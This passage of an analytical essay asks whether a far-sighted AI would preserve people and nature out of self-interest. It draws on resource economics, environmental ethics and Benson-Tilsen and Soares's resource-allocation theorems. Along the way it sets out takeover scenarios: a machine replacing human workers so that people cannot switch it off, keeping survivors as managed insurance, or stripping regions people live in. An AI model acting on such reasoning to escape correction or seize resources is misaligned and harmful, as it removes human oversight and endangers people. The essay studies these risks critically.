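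This protection depends on how hard the fish are to catch, which technology can change. If better boats lowered the break-even stock from 0.2K to 0.1K, the owner with δ = 8 per cent would keep 0.25K instead of 0.37K. At a break-even stock of 0.01K, the owner would keep only about 0.07K. Bostrom lists better technology as one of five instrumental goals, so a far-sighted machine has reason to make the fish easier to catch, which would weaken their protection.

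Some species have little of this protection. Diekert points out that as a perfectly schooling species declines, it occupies a smaller area but stays just as dense. The last school is then no harder to fish than the first. Munro and Sumaila also give Clark's stricter condition for extinction. If even the last fish sells for more than it costs to catch, extinction pays whenever δ is more than twice r. This threshold is higher than in the costless model because thinning the stock can still raise costs, even if they never reach the price.

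Economists disagree about how often real fisheries meet such conditions. *Economics of overexploitation revisited* (Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn, 2007) examined four fisheries, including one for orange roughy, a long-lived, slow-growing fish. In all four, the most profitable stock was larger than the one that gives the maximum sustainable catch. According to the University of Washington, once the fish reached their target abundance, boats could land the same or a slightly smaller catch with 20 to 30 per cent less effort. The researchers also concluded that profits would turn negative long before a stock ran out.

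In their 2010 article *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, Clark, Munro and Sumaila replied that extinction could still be a private owner's best strategy. Grafton and his colleagues answered in a comment that extinction can't be assumed, because the most profitable stock may be large even when the stock grows very slowly and the discount rate is much higher than its growth rate.

The argument then turned to two numbers in the equation for the catch: α, which measures how the catch responds to fishing effort, and β, which measures how it responds to the size of the stock. Clark showed that extinction is never profitable in Grafton's model if α + β is greater than 1. If the sum is 1 or less, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes it profitable. Munro and Sumaila, who sided with Clark, report that Grafton's own estimates for the fishery at issue summed to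 exactly 1. The safety of that stock therefore depends on facts about boats and prices that could change, although the estimates don't show that anyone would profit from wiping out the fish.

They also discuss a consideration that can limit the catch even when fish cost nothing to catch. *Existence value* is the value people place on a species simply because it exists. Private owners usually give it very little weight, so a public manager who counts it may conserve fish that a private owner would sell. Adding existence value changes the objective, much as rewarding an agent for an intact vase does.

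A stock that is already small may be in danger even if its owner is patient. Cropper's *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (1988) studied species with a minimum viable population, below which they decline even if nobody hunts them. Just above that level, the stock grows so slowly that a profitable harvest may be several generations away. If the surplus above the minimum is one tonne and grows by at most 5 per cent a year, it takes at least 94 years to reach 100 tonnes. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, a dollar earned then is worth about 16 cents today.

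Cropper proved that if a stock starts close enough to its minimum viable level, killing it off is more profitable than waiting, even at a low discount rate and even if the last fish would be infinitely expensive to catch. The result requires only that catching some fish is still profitable once the stock is below that minimum. She also found that a large enough starting stock can survive a high discount rate. Her model assumes that the resource is not essential for survival, so it covers only replaceable inputs.

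Some planners have a discount rate that falls over time, so they are impatient about the next few years but more patient about choices between distant dates. *Optimal harvesting of fish stocks under a time-varying discount rate* describes how such a planner runs the stock down at first and intends to let it recover later. The plan works only if the planner sticks to it. The stock may also no longer be worth rebuilding if it falls close to its minimum, as Cropper's result suggests.

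### Land with a better-paying use

Clark's owner can decide what to do with the fish but not with the sea, whereas a landowner can also clear a forest and plant something else. Swanson (1994), in *The Economics of Extinction Revisited and Revised*, therefore treats extinction as the conversion of one kind of asset into another. A state deciding where to invest keeps species that are valuable and grow quickly, and lets those with low value or slow growth decline.

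In *The Underlying Causes of Biodiversity Decline*, Swanson describes three ways this happens. An owner may sell off a valuable but slow-growing stock, as states do when they fell tropical hardwoods and spend the money on schools or hospitals. A state may decide that a species isn't worth the cost of guarding, and leave it to poachers. Four African countries that spent about $15 per square kilometre on parks and protection together lost about 600,000 elephants in the 1980s. Or people may want the land for something else. When ranchers clear a forest, they destroy plants and insects that nobody wanted to harvest and that scientists may not have described.

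Swanson says these last species are "undercut rather than overexploited". The trout in the pump-maker's river are in the same position. The machine has no use for trout, so rising harvest costs don't protect them. They survive only as long as no change to the river would serve the machine better than leaving it as it is, such as making it a drain for a larger furnace or drying it out to build a factory on the bed.

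Most species struggle in this competition because people concentrate their investment on a few. Swanson notes that only about twenty species supply most of the world's food, and that the share of land used for these specialised species rose by 37.5 per cent in the developing world between 1960 and 1980. He attributes this partly to economies of scale, since adopting an agricultural method that others already use is cheaper than developing one for local plants and animals. A machine economy could be similarly biased towards standard parts and sites, in which case unusual wildlife would only make a place harder to build on.

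Converting natural habitat to more intensive use can profit its owner even when it makes society as a whole poorer. *State of the world's birds 2008* (2008) reports that habitat loses about half its total economic value, on average, when people convert it this way. The figure comes from five case studies and includes ecological services that nobody buys or sells. A landowner who isn't paid for those services loses no income when they disappear, so their loss is a strong reason for a government, but not for the owner, to protect the habitat.

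### Patience as a reason to replace

In Clark's model, a lower discount rate always leads the owner to keep at least as many fish. But the owner in that model has no substitute for the stock. Building a substitute usually means spending a lot now to save money for years, and a patient agent values those savings more than an impatient one does.

Suppose the pump-maker could get a sealed cooling system for the effort of making 50 pumps. Using it instead of the river would save 1 pump's worth of effort each period, starting immediately. The savings are worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) pumps.

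| Discount factor | Value of the savings | Cost of the substitute | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 10 | 50 | Keep the river |
| γ = 0.99 | 100 | 50 | Replace the river |

The choice changes at γ = 0.98. The less patient machine won't buy the system until the price falls below 10, but the more patient one buys it now, as Omohundro's point about efficiency improvements would suggest. It then no longer has a reason to keep the river cool or flowing.

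Because patience has two effects, a resource can be safe only when its owner is moderately patient. Suppose a machine owns a stock with r = 8 per cent that costs nothing to harvest, and a substitute would cost 50 and save 1 a year. If we treat selling and replacing the stock as separate decisions, a machine with γ below about 0.93 sells it off, and one with γ above 0.98 replaces it. Self-interest reliably preserves the stock only between those values. These numbers are illustrative, and others would widen the range or eliminate it, but we can't assume that a more far-sighted owner is safer.

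Economists have found versions of this reversal in more detailed models. Farzin (1984), in *The Effect of the Discount Rate on Depletion of Exhaustible Resources*, showed that, contrary to what economists had believed, a lower discount rate does not always conserve resources such as oil or ore. The effect depends on how much capital it takes to extract the resource and to produce a substitute, and on the size of the stock. For at least two ranges of stock size, a lower discount rate speeds depletion.

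Bulte and van Soest (1996), in *A Note on High Discount Rates and Depletion of Primary Forests*, considered a logging company in a tropical forest. Old forest has no net growth, but after selective logging the younger trees get more light and grow. Cutting old trees is therefore partly an investment in a growing forest. In their simulations, raising the discount rate delayed the loss of the old forest over some of the range and hastened it over the rest. Because they chose the numbers arbitrarily, the simulations show that a higher discount rate can delay the loss but give little evidence of how often it does.

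Patience can reduce conservation even when the decision-maker values living things for their own sake. *When a High Discount Rate Encourages Biodiversity* (Rowthorn and Brown, 1999) presents a growth model in which people get satisfaction from the existence of species and must decide how much land to leave for them. A high discount rate preserves more land if people readily accept manufactured goods in place of species, and in some cases even if they don't. This may be partly because patient societies invest more. According to *Discounting ethics and options for maintaining biodiversity and ecosystem integrity*, a low discount rate across a whole economy could encourage more growth and, with it, more environmental destruction.

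Short-sightedness is still unsafe, since an impatient owner sells off slow-growing stocks and dumps slag in the river. But premise 3 requires both patience and an input that no affordable investment can replace.

### What an advanced AI would need

Today's AI systems depend on people at almost every stage. People mine the minerals, run the chip factories and power stations, and repair the data centres. If everyone stopped work, the machines would stop soon afterwards. A system with a long-term goal therefore has a strong reason, at least for now, to avoid a disaster that would kill the people it depends on.

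An AI is likely to need some of these inputs for longer than others. It will always need energy and some kind of computing hardware. It doesn't need today's power stations or chip factories in particular, but they are so complicated that replacing them would be slow and expensive. Human labour is replaceable if robots can do the work. An AI may need human expertise only for a time, because once engineers have taught it how to run a chip factory, it can retain that knowledge without them.

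Replacing the human workforce would be an investment like the cooling system. The machine would pay a great deal to build robots, mines and factories, then save on wages, food and housing for as long as it operated. If the project cost 50 times the yearly saving, a machine with a yearly γ above 0.98 would begin at once. A machine that no longer needed people could also protect itself from them, which adds to the benefit because, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, people might switch it off or build a rival.

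Human workers are still hard to replace. Even with a working prototype, building enough robots would take a decade or two, according to the Asterisk discussion. Throughout that period, a machine would have reason to treat its workers carefully, because a strike or an epidemic could stop the factories building their replacements. This dependence would give people some time to change the machine's objective or limit what it controls, but it would also give the machine a reason to shorten that period.

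### Whether machines and living things need the same world

If machines needed much the same conditions as people, they might protect those conditions even after they no longer needed human labour. Lovelock hoped for this when he predicted that machines would rely on living things to keep the Earth cool. Others argue instead that artificial and organic needs barely overlap, an argument they call *substrate-needs convergence*. The substrate is the physical material a system is made of.

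The argument starts from the fact that every machine part eventually fails, so machines that sustain themselves without people must keep producing new parts. For that they need mines, chemical plants, chip factories and assembly plants, and the conditions in which these work well. Some parts and software will happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help similar ones get made, and these will become more common whether or not any machine planned it. Over many generations, the machines' combined effects will push the environment towards conditions that suit making more machines.

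Hardware and people need very different conditions. The human body depends on continuous chemical reactions that need roughly room temperature throughout life. Hardware is made of materials that hardly react at ordinary temperatures, so it can work across a much wider range. Shaping those materials may take extreme heat. Proponents conclude that the environment would eventually become unlivable for people. They think a machine's own safety checks would not prevent this, because the checks remove only the harmful variations they can detect, and the others spread.

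This argument doesn't depend on the goal-directed planning behind Bostrom's thesis, so it would apply even to machines whose designers had given them kind objectives, but it is much harder to establish. Proponents support it with analogies, such as a parasite that makes rats lose their fear of cats, but analogies don't show how quickly selection would work or whether a capable machine could control it. People already run hot furnaces and dusty mines without making the planet uninhabitable. A chip that tolerates a wide range of temperatures also works at room temperature, so its tolerance gives a machine no reason to heat the air.

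A machine that doesn't breathe, eat or drink gains nothing directly from clean air, fertile soil or safe water, so it has one less reason to protect them. This difference in needs doesn't guarantee a conflict, but one could arise from competition for land, energy and cooling, as Swanson describes. For example, the machine might replace a farm with a solar plant because the land would earn it more that way, even if it had no objection to farming.

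### The cost of replacing a biosphere

A defender of premise 3 can reply that the living world is much harder to replace than a cooling pipe. Ecosystems filter water, hold soil in place and affect the climate, and nobody fully understands how they do it. A machine that destroyed an ecosystem might find out too late that it had needed that ecosystem.

In the replacement calculation, a machine keeps the original as long as the substitute costs more than the yearly saving divided by (1 − γ). If replacing an ecosystem's services cost 5,000 times what it saved each year, only a machine with γ above 0.9998 would do it. This protection is substantial and could last for centuries if the cost stayed high. However, it is weakest against the extremely far-sighted agents that the protection argument is supposed to make safe. It also covers only the services, not whatever else people value in the ecosystem,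 so a machine might keep the wetland that filters its water and drain the one next to it.

An agent may also protect an ecosystem because it doesn't know what would happen without it. Suppose the pump-maker would make 20 fewer pumps a year if it spared the trout. It estimates a 5 per cent chance that without trout the river would fill with weeds and reduce its output by 1,000 pumps a year. That is an expected loss of 50 pumps a year, which is more than 20, so it spares the trout.

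Suppose a study that used 1,000 pumps would settle whether the trout are useful to the machine. There is a 95 per cent chance that it would show they are useless and save the machine 20 pumps a year, so the average saving is 19 pumps a year. At γ = 0.9, those savings are worth 190 pumps, so the machine skips the study and keeps protecting the trout. At γ = 0.99, they are worth 1,900, so it runs the study and will probably stop protecting them. Patience favours research for the same reason it favours a cooling system, which is that the large outlay is made once and the savings can continue for a very long time.

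Some ecosystems may be too complicated for any affordable study to settle what they do, and then the machine's caution could last much longer. But uncertainty does not always favour keeping a resource. Hanson (1977), in *The Allocation of a Natural Resource*, studied a planner who doesn't know what a substitute for an exhaustible resource will cost. Under several assumptions about production, this uncertainty leads a risk-neutral planner, who cares only about the average result, to use more of the resource at the start and leave more capital for the future. Strong risk aversion can reverse this. A pump-maker that maximises the expected number of pumps is risk-neutral about pumps, so its designers would have to build in the risk aversion that might make it more careful.

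## Whether protecting what is useful protects what people value

Suppose the pump-maker will always need the river, because it can afford no other coolant and would gain nothing by using the river up. Then the first three premises of the protection argument hold for the river. The trout are safe only if premise 4 also holds, meaning that what the pump-maker protects for its own use is close enough to what people value.

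### Protection under a description

An instrumental reason to protect something covers only the features that make it useful. The pump-maker needs the river as a coolant, so it has reason to keep enough cold, clear water flowing past its intake. A machine that needed a forest to store carbon would count tonnes of carbon, and a thousand tonnes in an ancient wood would serve it no better than a thousand tonnes in rows of a single species. A machine that needed a population for its labour would count hours and skills, and would have no instrumental reason to preserve anything else about the people.

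The function f(x) gives the useful features of a river in condition x, here the volume, clarity and temperature of the water at the intake. People also care about other features, h(x), such as whether trout live there. Any two conditions with the same f serve the furnaces equally well, so the machine picks whichever takes fewer resources to maintain. Premise 4 is true of the river only if the way to secure f that takes the fewest resources also secures h.

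Suppose the machine can keep the water cold and clear in two ways. It can leave the woods upstream standing, since they shade the water and hold the banks in place, and give up timber worth 30 pumps a year. Or it can fell the woods and run the river through a covered concrete channel, which takes 20 pumps a year to maintain. It chooses the channel, and the river loses its trout. If the timber were worth only 10 pumps a year, the machine would keep the woods and the trout would live. Because both amounts recur every year, the choice is the same at every discount factor.

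In *Intrinsic Value in Nature*, the environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott imagines Abraham Lincoln trying to end American slavery by appealing to the planters' self-interest. Planters could lay off hired workers in slack seasons, whereas they had to feed, clothe and shelter enslaved people all year. Hiring workers would also save them the cost of guards and of catching runaways. Callicott argues that these would be the wrong reasons for doing the right thing. They would also be unreliable, because slavery would be cheaper than hired labour where work was steady and guards cost little.

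Useful and valued features do sometimes occur together. Duck hunters and birdwatchers want birds for different reasons, but both need wetlands, where underwater plants support migrating waterfowl. Minteer recounts in *Unity among Environmentalists?*, his introduction to the essay collection *Nature in Common?*, that hunting groups such as Ducks Unlimited and wildlife groups such as Audubon have both worked to protect these wetlands. Hunters have an interest in the whole marsh because wild ducks need it.

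Protecting what is useful about the same ducks can also fail to protect what people value about them. Ducks swallow grit to help digestion, and in ponds where people hunt, they also swallow spent lead shot and die slowly of poisoning. Rolston reports in *Converging versus Reconstituting Environmental Ethics* that two to three million ducks and geese used to die this way each year. The deaths hardly affected the total population, because ducks breed so fast. Steel shot would have prevented the poisoning, but hunters and manufacturers resisted it for decades because it cost a little more and wore out gun barrels a little faster. A hunter who values ducks only as targets has good reason to save the marsh but almost none to change his ammunition. Clark's fishery owner, who counts tonnes of fish, is in the same position.

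### Norton's convergence hypothesis

The wetlands are one of Bryan Norton's examples. Since the early 1970s, many environmental philosophers had argued that a human-centred ethic could not protect nature properly. In 1973, Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth setting out to destroy every species of plant and animal. Routley argued that if only humans matter, the man does nothing wrong.

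Norton thought this dispute about values mattered much less for policy than philosophers supposed. *Toward Unity among Environmentalists* (1991) describes two people who both want to keep a strip mine out of a wilderness, one because the place is sacred and the other because people enjoy visiting it. They may later disagree about a car park, but Norton predicted that they would generally favour the same policies, provided that one considers the full range of human interests far into the future and the other has a consistent view of nature's own value. He called this the *convergence hypothesis*. It is separate from Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence, though both predict that agents with different values will want some of the same things.

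Norton's main reason was that everything both sides value depends on ecological processes that take generations. If a landscape's soil and water have failed, nobody can keep fishing, birdwatching or praying there, and nobody can preserve its species for their own sake. He also counted much more than economic gain among human interests. Nature can have what he called *transformative value* when contact with it leads people to replace selfish or wasteful preferences with better ones. According to Minteer, Norton preferred to argue for conservation from the need to maintain options for future generations, which is similar to the protection argument except that the options are those of human beings.

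American law gives Norton some support. Minteer points out that the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 and the federal rules on wetlands justify strong protection mainly on grounds of human health, safety and welfare. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 is harder to classify. *Ethical Convergence and the Endangered Species Act* (2016) treats it as support for Norton, but *Should Endangered Species Have Standing?* (2009) argues that the Act implicitly gives listed species intrinsic value because it lets anyone sue on their behalf.

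Critics concentrate on species that nobody needs. Callicott, who called Norton "dead wrong", uses the Devil's Hole pupfish, a desert fish that farmers threatened by pumping groundwater. The biologist Edwin Pister helped win its case in the US Supreme Court. Colleagues kept asking him what good the fish was, and for years he tried to name a use. He suggested, for instance, that its kidneys, which cope with extremely salty water, might teach doctors about kidney disease. Eventually he replied, "What good are you?" Callicott adds an argument from the biologist David Ehrenfeld that the rarest species, which are the most likely to die out, are also the least likely to affect their ecosystem. If Ehrenfeld is right, protecting species because we depend on them gives the least protection to the rarest ones, which need it most.

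Norton answers that even an obscure species can be a moral resource. He believes, as Thoreau did, that carefully observing other species helps a person live better. Rolston objects that Norton can always find some such benefit because he keeps changing what counts as one. Norton wants wolves to survive so that future generations can experience real wilderness. Rolston paraphrases this as wanting wolves to make Norton's grandchildren shiver in their sleeping bags. If every attachment to an animal counts as a human interest, it is hard to see what evidence could show that the two sides disagree.

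Rolston's test case is Royal Chitwan National Park in Nepal, a refuge for Bengal tigers in a region whose population grew from 36,000 in 1950 to 8.6 million in 1991. Most of these people were poor, and soldiers kept them from farming or grazing cattle in the park. Tourism gives the government a reason to keep the tigers, but Rolston thinks local people would vote to get rid of them and that the park would probably never have existed without groups that valued endangered species for their own sake. He defends the policy even though it keeps people hungry. Many people who care about human welfare would reject it, and that disagreement is evidence against convergence.

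Other critics reach similar conclusions about policy as a whole. Laura Westra argued that Norton's position gives no answer in difficult cases, and that an ethic based on ecosystem integrity does better. *The Relevance of Environmental Ethical Theories for Policy Making* (Stenmark 2002) names population growth, wilderness preservation and wildlife management as areas where different basic values lead to different policies. *Convergence in environmental values* (Minteer and Manning 2000) defends Norton against Callicott and Westra on empirical and conceptual grounds. In a passage that Rolston quotes, Norton claims only that the interests of humans and other species "usually converge".

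Brian Steverson's objection matters most for machines. In *Contextualism and Norton's convergence hypothesis*, he argued that Norton's case-by-case approach would not protect species as fully as people who value them for themselves would want. He also appealed to an imaginary world in which people have nearly complete biological knowledge. People there could presumably tell which species they could safely lose. Norton (1997) replied in *Convergence and Contextualism* that saving every species in every situation is hard to defend, and that an imaginary world cannot refute his hypothesis, which is about real policies. This reply is a fair defence of a claim about people, who lack such knowledge, but it gives much less support to a prediction about a superintelligence, which might acquire it.

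### A far-sighted party without human needs

Norton (2008), in *Convergence, Noninstrumental Value and the Semantics of ‘Love’*, gives a biological reason for convergence. A human being is "a large and complex animal", so its well-being is tied to that of other species. The pump-maker has no such body to connect its interests with those of the trout.

The pump-maker also lacks human tastes, on which Norton's hardest cases mostly depend. Norton wants wolves back because he loves them and hopes that later generations will too, not because anyone needs them for food. He uses this example to reject the charge that a human-centred view leaves no room for love of nature, and he doubts that anyone can divide values neatly into instrumental and intrinsic. If he is right, his hypothesis predicts agreement between two groups of people who both love wolves, and an agent that cares only about pumps belongs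 to neither group. Norton has never claimed that a purely economic interest in nature would lead to the same policies, and the pump-maker's interest is narrower than that.

"Far-sighted" also means something different for Norton than for the pump-maker. Norton's long view includes a moral obligation to people who are not yet born. A high discount factor gives the pump-maker more reason to think about pumps in the next century, but none to think about the children living then.

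Callicott's remaining argument, which he takes from Warwick Fox, is about the burden of proof. When people value a forest only for its uses, conservationists have to show why a company should not fell it. If people accepted that the forest had value of its own, the company would have to justify felling it. A maximiser with no final goal that covers forests always leaves the burden with those who want to keep the forest, because it fells the trees as soon as its best estimate favours doing so.

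### Humanity as a source of patterns

A defender of premise 4 could look for something that any intelligent machine would need and only a living civilisation could supply. The speculative essay on complexity preservation suggests that new patterns to learn fit this description. It treats learning as compression, which means finding regularities that let a mind store its experience in a shorter form. A mind that compresses the world better can predict it better, which helps with almost any goal. The machine gains nothing new from its own simulations, because it already has the patterns it built into them. It must therefore look to the outside world, where stars and gas planets offer little and human civilisation is the richest known source. Even a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have reason to seek these patterns, in case it someday had to outwit a rival with a different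 goal.

The author also infers that the machine would leave people alone, because interference would contaminate the data. If this inference held, the machine would protect people's freedom as well as their existence, which few other versions of the protection argument try to show. But the inference applies only while people pose no threat to the machine's survival, and people left free enough to produce uncontaminated data would also be free to build a rival machine.

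The claim about simulations is doubtful too. Chess programs have become far better than any human by playing against themselves. Everything they learned was implicit in the rules, but working it out was still very useful.

Patterns are useful to the pump-maker only if they help it make pumps, and the supply of useful ones may run down. Suppose that observing humanity is worth 1,000 pumps in the first year and 10 per cent less in each later year, while the land and energy people use could make 50 pumps a year. After about 28 years, the pump-maker would gain more by taking the land and energy. If the value of observing people fell by only 1 per cent a year, it would wait about 300 years. The discount factor does not affect either date, because the pump-maker can reconsider every year and needs only to compare how many pumps each option would add that year. People would be safe indefinitely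 only if they kept producing discoveries worth more pumps than the land and energy they use.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed making the search for patterns a machine's final goal. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) describes the proposal as rewarding an agent for finding better ways to compress what it has experienced. Schmidhuber expected this drive to produce science and art. After he presented the idea at the 2009 Singularity Summit, Yudkowsky answered that a machine could get more reward by building a device that encrypted long strings of 1s and then revealed the key. Each time the device revealed a key, data that had looked random would become trivial to compress. This reply defeats compression as a final goal. It doesn't apply to the paperclip maker, which seeks patterns only for their use, but that machine has no reason to value human patterns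 that are useless to it.

Schmidhuber has also made conflicting claims about whether machines will find people interesting. The title of his interview with The Hindu sums up one prediction: *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*. But he told the consulting firm BCG that people need not fear much smarter machines, because most beings are mainly interested in others like themselves. By that reasoning, machines would mainly be interested in other machines.

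On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence in search of varied perspectives could design AI minds that differed from one another far more than people do and used less energy. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* applies the same argument to a machine that values symmetry. Humans are roughly symmetrical and make many wheels, but the machine could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical. Even if it valued a kind of symmetry that only humans had, it could clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies using as few resources as possible. Yudkowsky and Soares think the stated plan of Elon Musk's company xAI to make an AI that cares about truth and curiosity fails for the same reason, because today's population is not the best possible source of either.

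### Recordings, samples and managed populations

Even if human patterns stayed valuable, the machine might not need eight billion living people to supply them. Recordings would be enough for anything people have already done. A recording of a real city contains real patterns, so the distinction between real and simulated complexity does not rule recordings out. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a machine interested in its own history might preserve human brains in amber, or keep a digital file of how people's atoms were arranged, and might sell copies to distant aliens. Both methods would preserve the history without keeping the people alive.

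A recording can't invent anything, so a machine seeking new patterns might keep some people alive. It could keep far fewer than exist now. A random sample of about 3 million people has a 95 per cent chance of including someone with a trait that only one person in a million has, and 3 million is less than 0.04 per cent of the present population. The best objection is that much of civilisation's complexity, including its markets, languages and wars, comes from large numbers of people dealing with one another, so a machine that wanted to study it would need whole cities or countries. But that machine would have as much reason to preserve the wars as the languages, and it might start more wars if it judged that the extra data justified interfering with what it was studying.

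A machine might also keep people as insurance. The forum post *Living with AGI* imagines a machine that keeps humans as caretakers who could repair its systems after a disaster. This is one of the more plausible uses for people, because a fault that disabled every machine at once might leave humans unharmed. But the machine would need only enough people to restart the machines, and a few thousand trained technicians on a guarded site could do that. In a comment on the post, its author describes the survivors as "tightly managed pets or biological insurance". Even if the machine treated them well, they would lack one kind of freedom, because it could still interfere with them at will.

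### The conservation analogy

People protect many species that they don't use, and some writers hope that machines would protect people in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares's main reply, on If Anyone Builds It, is that an AI would probably end up with strange desires of its own and so would not want to conserve anything the way people do. Their second reply is the point about pandas and earwigs, that a taste for preservation would be selective. They conclude that an AI would have to care about people's flourishing in particular.

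Both replies, and the hope they answer, concern final goals. Someone who protects pandas out of affection does not do so because pandas are useful, so the example is not evidence of what a machine would do out of self-interest. A reader could accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about pandas and still think that a machine would keep people because it needed them. They answer that view with a separate argument about efficiency. Because that argument depends on how efficient people are compared with the alternatives, it could fail for a particular purpose, at least for a time, in a way that the reply about strange desires could not.

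The complexity essay blurs this distinction when it cites human conservation as evidence. Its author notes that governments shield isolated peoples of the Nicobar Islands from contact and that space agencies sterilise their Mars probes. From this he or she infers that intelligent beings come to value complexity as they gain power. But people have moral reasons to leave the islanders alone, and a machine would not acquire those just by becoming more capable. The Mars probes are a better example of self-interest, since microbes from Earth could ruin the search for Martian life. But that is a reason only to keep Mars uncontaminated, and only until the search is over.

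## What happens to things the objective leaves out

The pump-maker has no use for the trout, and its objective doesn't mention them, so one might expect it to ignore them. The physicist Frank Tipler expects powerful machines to ignore humanity because resources are so abundant elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares report his view and built their mathematical model partly to test such claims.

### A universe divided into regions

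The model divides the universe into a finite number of regions. At each time step, the agent chooses an action for every region. A region's next state depends only on its current state and on the action the agent takes there.

The agent also has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions at each step. The resources it sends to a region determine what it can do there. An action may use up resources, produce new ones or require the agent to have them. Technology counts as a resource, since a machine that turns ore into steel makes new actions possible.

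After a finite number of steps the agent stops. It then scores the universe by adding up a score for each region:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i, and Uᵢ is the score the agent gives that state. Indifference to region i means that Uᵢ is constant.

The agent follows the possible plan with the highest total. Because only the final state counts, it doesn't discount the future and will accept any loss along the way for a better result at the end. It is already as far-sighted as an agent can be, so if it fails to protect something, more foresight would not help.

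### When the agent takes from a region

In what follows, an agent *takes from* a region if its actions there add new resources to its pool. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for one region a *cheap lunch* if it needs some resources but eventually returns them all and yields something extra. Their example is building solar panels, which takes a lot of energy, but the panels eventually generate more than that. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with.

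They prove three theorems:

- Theorem 1 concerns an agent that is indifferent to a region. If one of its best plans leaves enough resources unused for a cheap lunch there, then at least one best plan takes from the region.
- Theorem 2 adds that the resources are useful. If they would let the agent score higher elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes from the region.
- Theorem 3 allows the agent to care about the region. Let Δ be the gap between the highest and lowest scores it could give the region. If the resources would raise its score elsewhere by more than Δ, every best plan still takes from the region.

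To prove Theorem 1, we start with an optimal plan that leaves the region alone and add the action that disturbs it. The agent can still do everything else it planned and is indifferent to what happens to the region, so the new plan scores just as well. The theorem is weak because the original plan is still optimal too. Under Theorem 2, the added action brings a gain, and however small that gain is, the original plan is no longer optimal.

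By Theorem 3, an agent will leave a region alone only if it cares about the region at least as much as it values using the region's resources elsewhere. Even an agent that cares that much may not leave the region alone, because it may want to change it.

Thorstad, who calls this the Regional Allocation Model, objects that such theorems are about the trade-offs an agent would accept and add little to familiar discussions of trade-offs. This is a fair objection to using them as evidence for instrumental convergence. But whether the trout are safe also depends on a trade-off, and Theorem 3 gives its exact terms.

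The theorems show less than they may seem to, because an agent can take from a region, in their sense, without ruining anything. Someone who puts a solar panel on a barn roof does this, and so does someone who catches a few trout a year from a healthy stock. In their discussion, Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the stronger claim that an indifferent agent will strip a region whenever this yields net resources. They illustrate this with a simpler world in which taking always destroys something.

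### The Bit Universe

In the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X (ruined). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns the bit into X. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its score is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by how much it values each region.

Suppose region A has four bits, all at 0, and each is worth 1 if the agent sets it to 1. Region H, where the humans live, also has four bits, but they are worth nothing to the agent. The agent starts with no energy. If it leaves H alone, it has to burn two of A's bits to flip the other two, but it can flip more than two if it burns H's bits instead.

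| Bits burned in H | Most 1s the agent can have in A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 |

Burning one bit in H gains the agent nothing, because it saves one of A's bits from burning but leaves no energy to flip it. Burning a second bit in H supplies that energy. The agent's best plan is to burn all four, which doubles its score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that if the other regions contain at least as many 0s as H has bits, every best plan burns all of H's bits or all but one.

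We can use the same example to calculate how much the agent must care about H to leave it alone. Suppose each unburned bit in H is worth c to the agent. Leaving H alone then scores 2 + 4c and burning all of it scores 4, so the agent leaves H alone only if c is at least 0.5. (Burning two bits scores 3 + 2c, which is never better than both of the other options.) Theorem 3 gives the same threshold, since H's energy is worth 2 elsewhere and its unburned bits are worth at most 4c to the agent.

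In that calculation, the agent wants H's bits left unburned and doesn't mind what they are. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also consider an agent that wants them to be 1s. However little weight it gives to H, it will leave at most one 0 there, because it could always burn one spare 0 to flip another. If the people in H wanted their row to read 0110, this agent would destroy that pattern, even though it cares about their region. Similarly, a machine rewarded for every trout might turn the whole river into a fish farm.

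### When one region needs another

Burning H can't damage A in the Bit Universe, so premise 2, the claim that an agent depends on its surroundings, is false there by assumption. The model therefore can't be evidence against that premise.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that their assumption of independent regions is "not entirely realistic", since the physical world has no boundaries between its parts. They made the assumption to describe an agent whose only reasons to act in a region are instrumental.

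The general model can represent some dependence, because a region can supply a resource for as long as it stays in a certain state, as the river supplies cold water while it flows. Drawing water still counts as taking from the region, so the theorems hold, but the best plan may be to draw the water and keep the river. The model cannot directly represent damage that spreads from one region to another, as when a company fells the woods on a hillside and the next storm floods the factory below.

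The proofs rely on the idea that extra resources can't hurt an agent, since it is free not to use them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that new options can't lower the best result an agent can expect, provided that all its old options remain available, are worth as much as before and require nothing extra. But acquiring something may take time, change the environment or provoke other people to respond. Draining the river, for example, doesn't meet these conditions if the furnaces then overheat.

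Adding dependence to the Bit Universe changes the result. Suppose the 1s in A count only if at least two of H's bits are unburned at the end. The agent now burns the other two and finishes with three 1s. If A needs all four of H's bits, the agent burns none of them and finishes with two 1s. Dependence protects only the part of H that the agent needs, and it fails if the agent can make a substitute. If two units of energy would replace everything H does for A, the agent burns all four bits, uses two units on the replacement, and still finishes with three 1s.

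An agent that values only the final state may also stop needing a region before the end. If A needed H's bits only while the agent was working, and energy was still useful afterwards, the agent would burn those bits as soon as the work was done. A pump-maker meant to run indefinitely would never finish its work, but one with a fixed closing date would have less and less reason to look after the river as the date approached.

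Tarsney objects more broadly that Bostrom's thesis is supposed to hold across a wide range of situations, so a theorem that assumes separate regions and particular rules for how resources produce more resources can give it only limited support. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also mention that their model is limited because it assumes an agent that finds the best plan, however hard it is to find. They expect a powerful enough system that only approximates this agent to strip the same regions if it can work out how, but they don't model the mistakes it might make.

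### What sparing the Earth would cost

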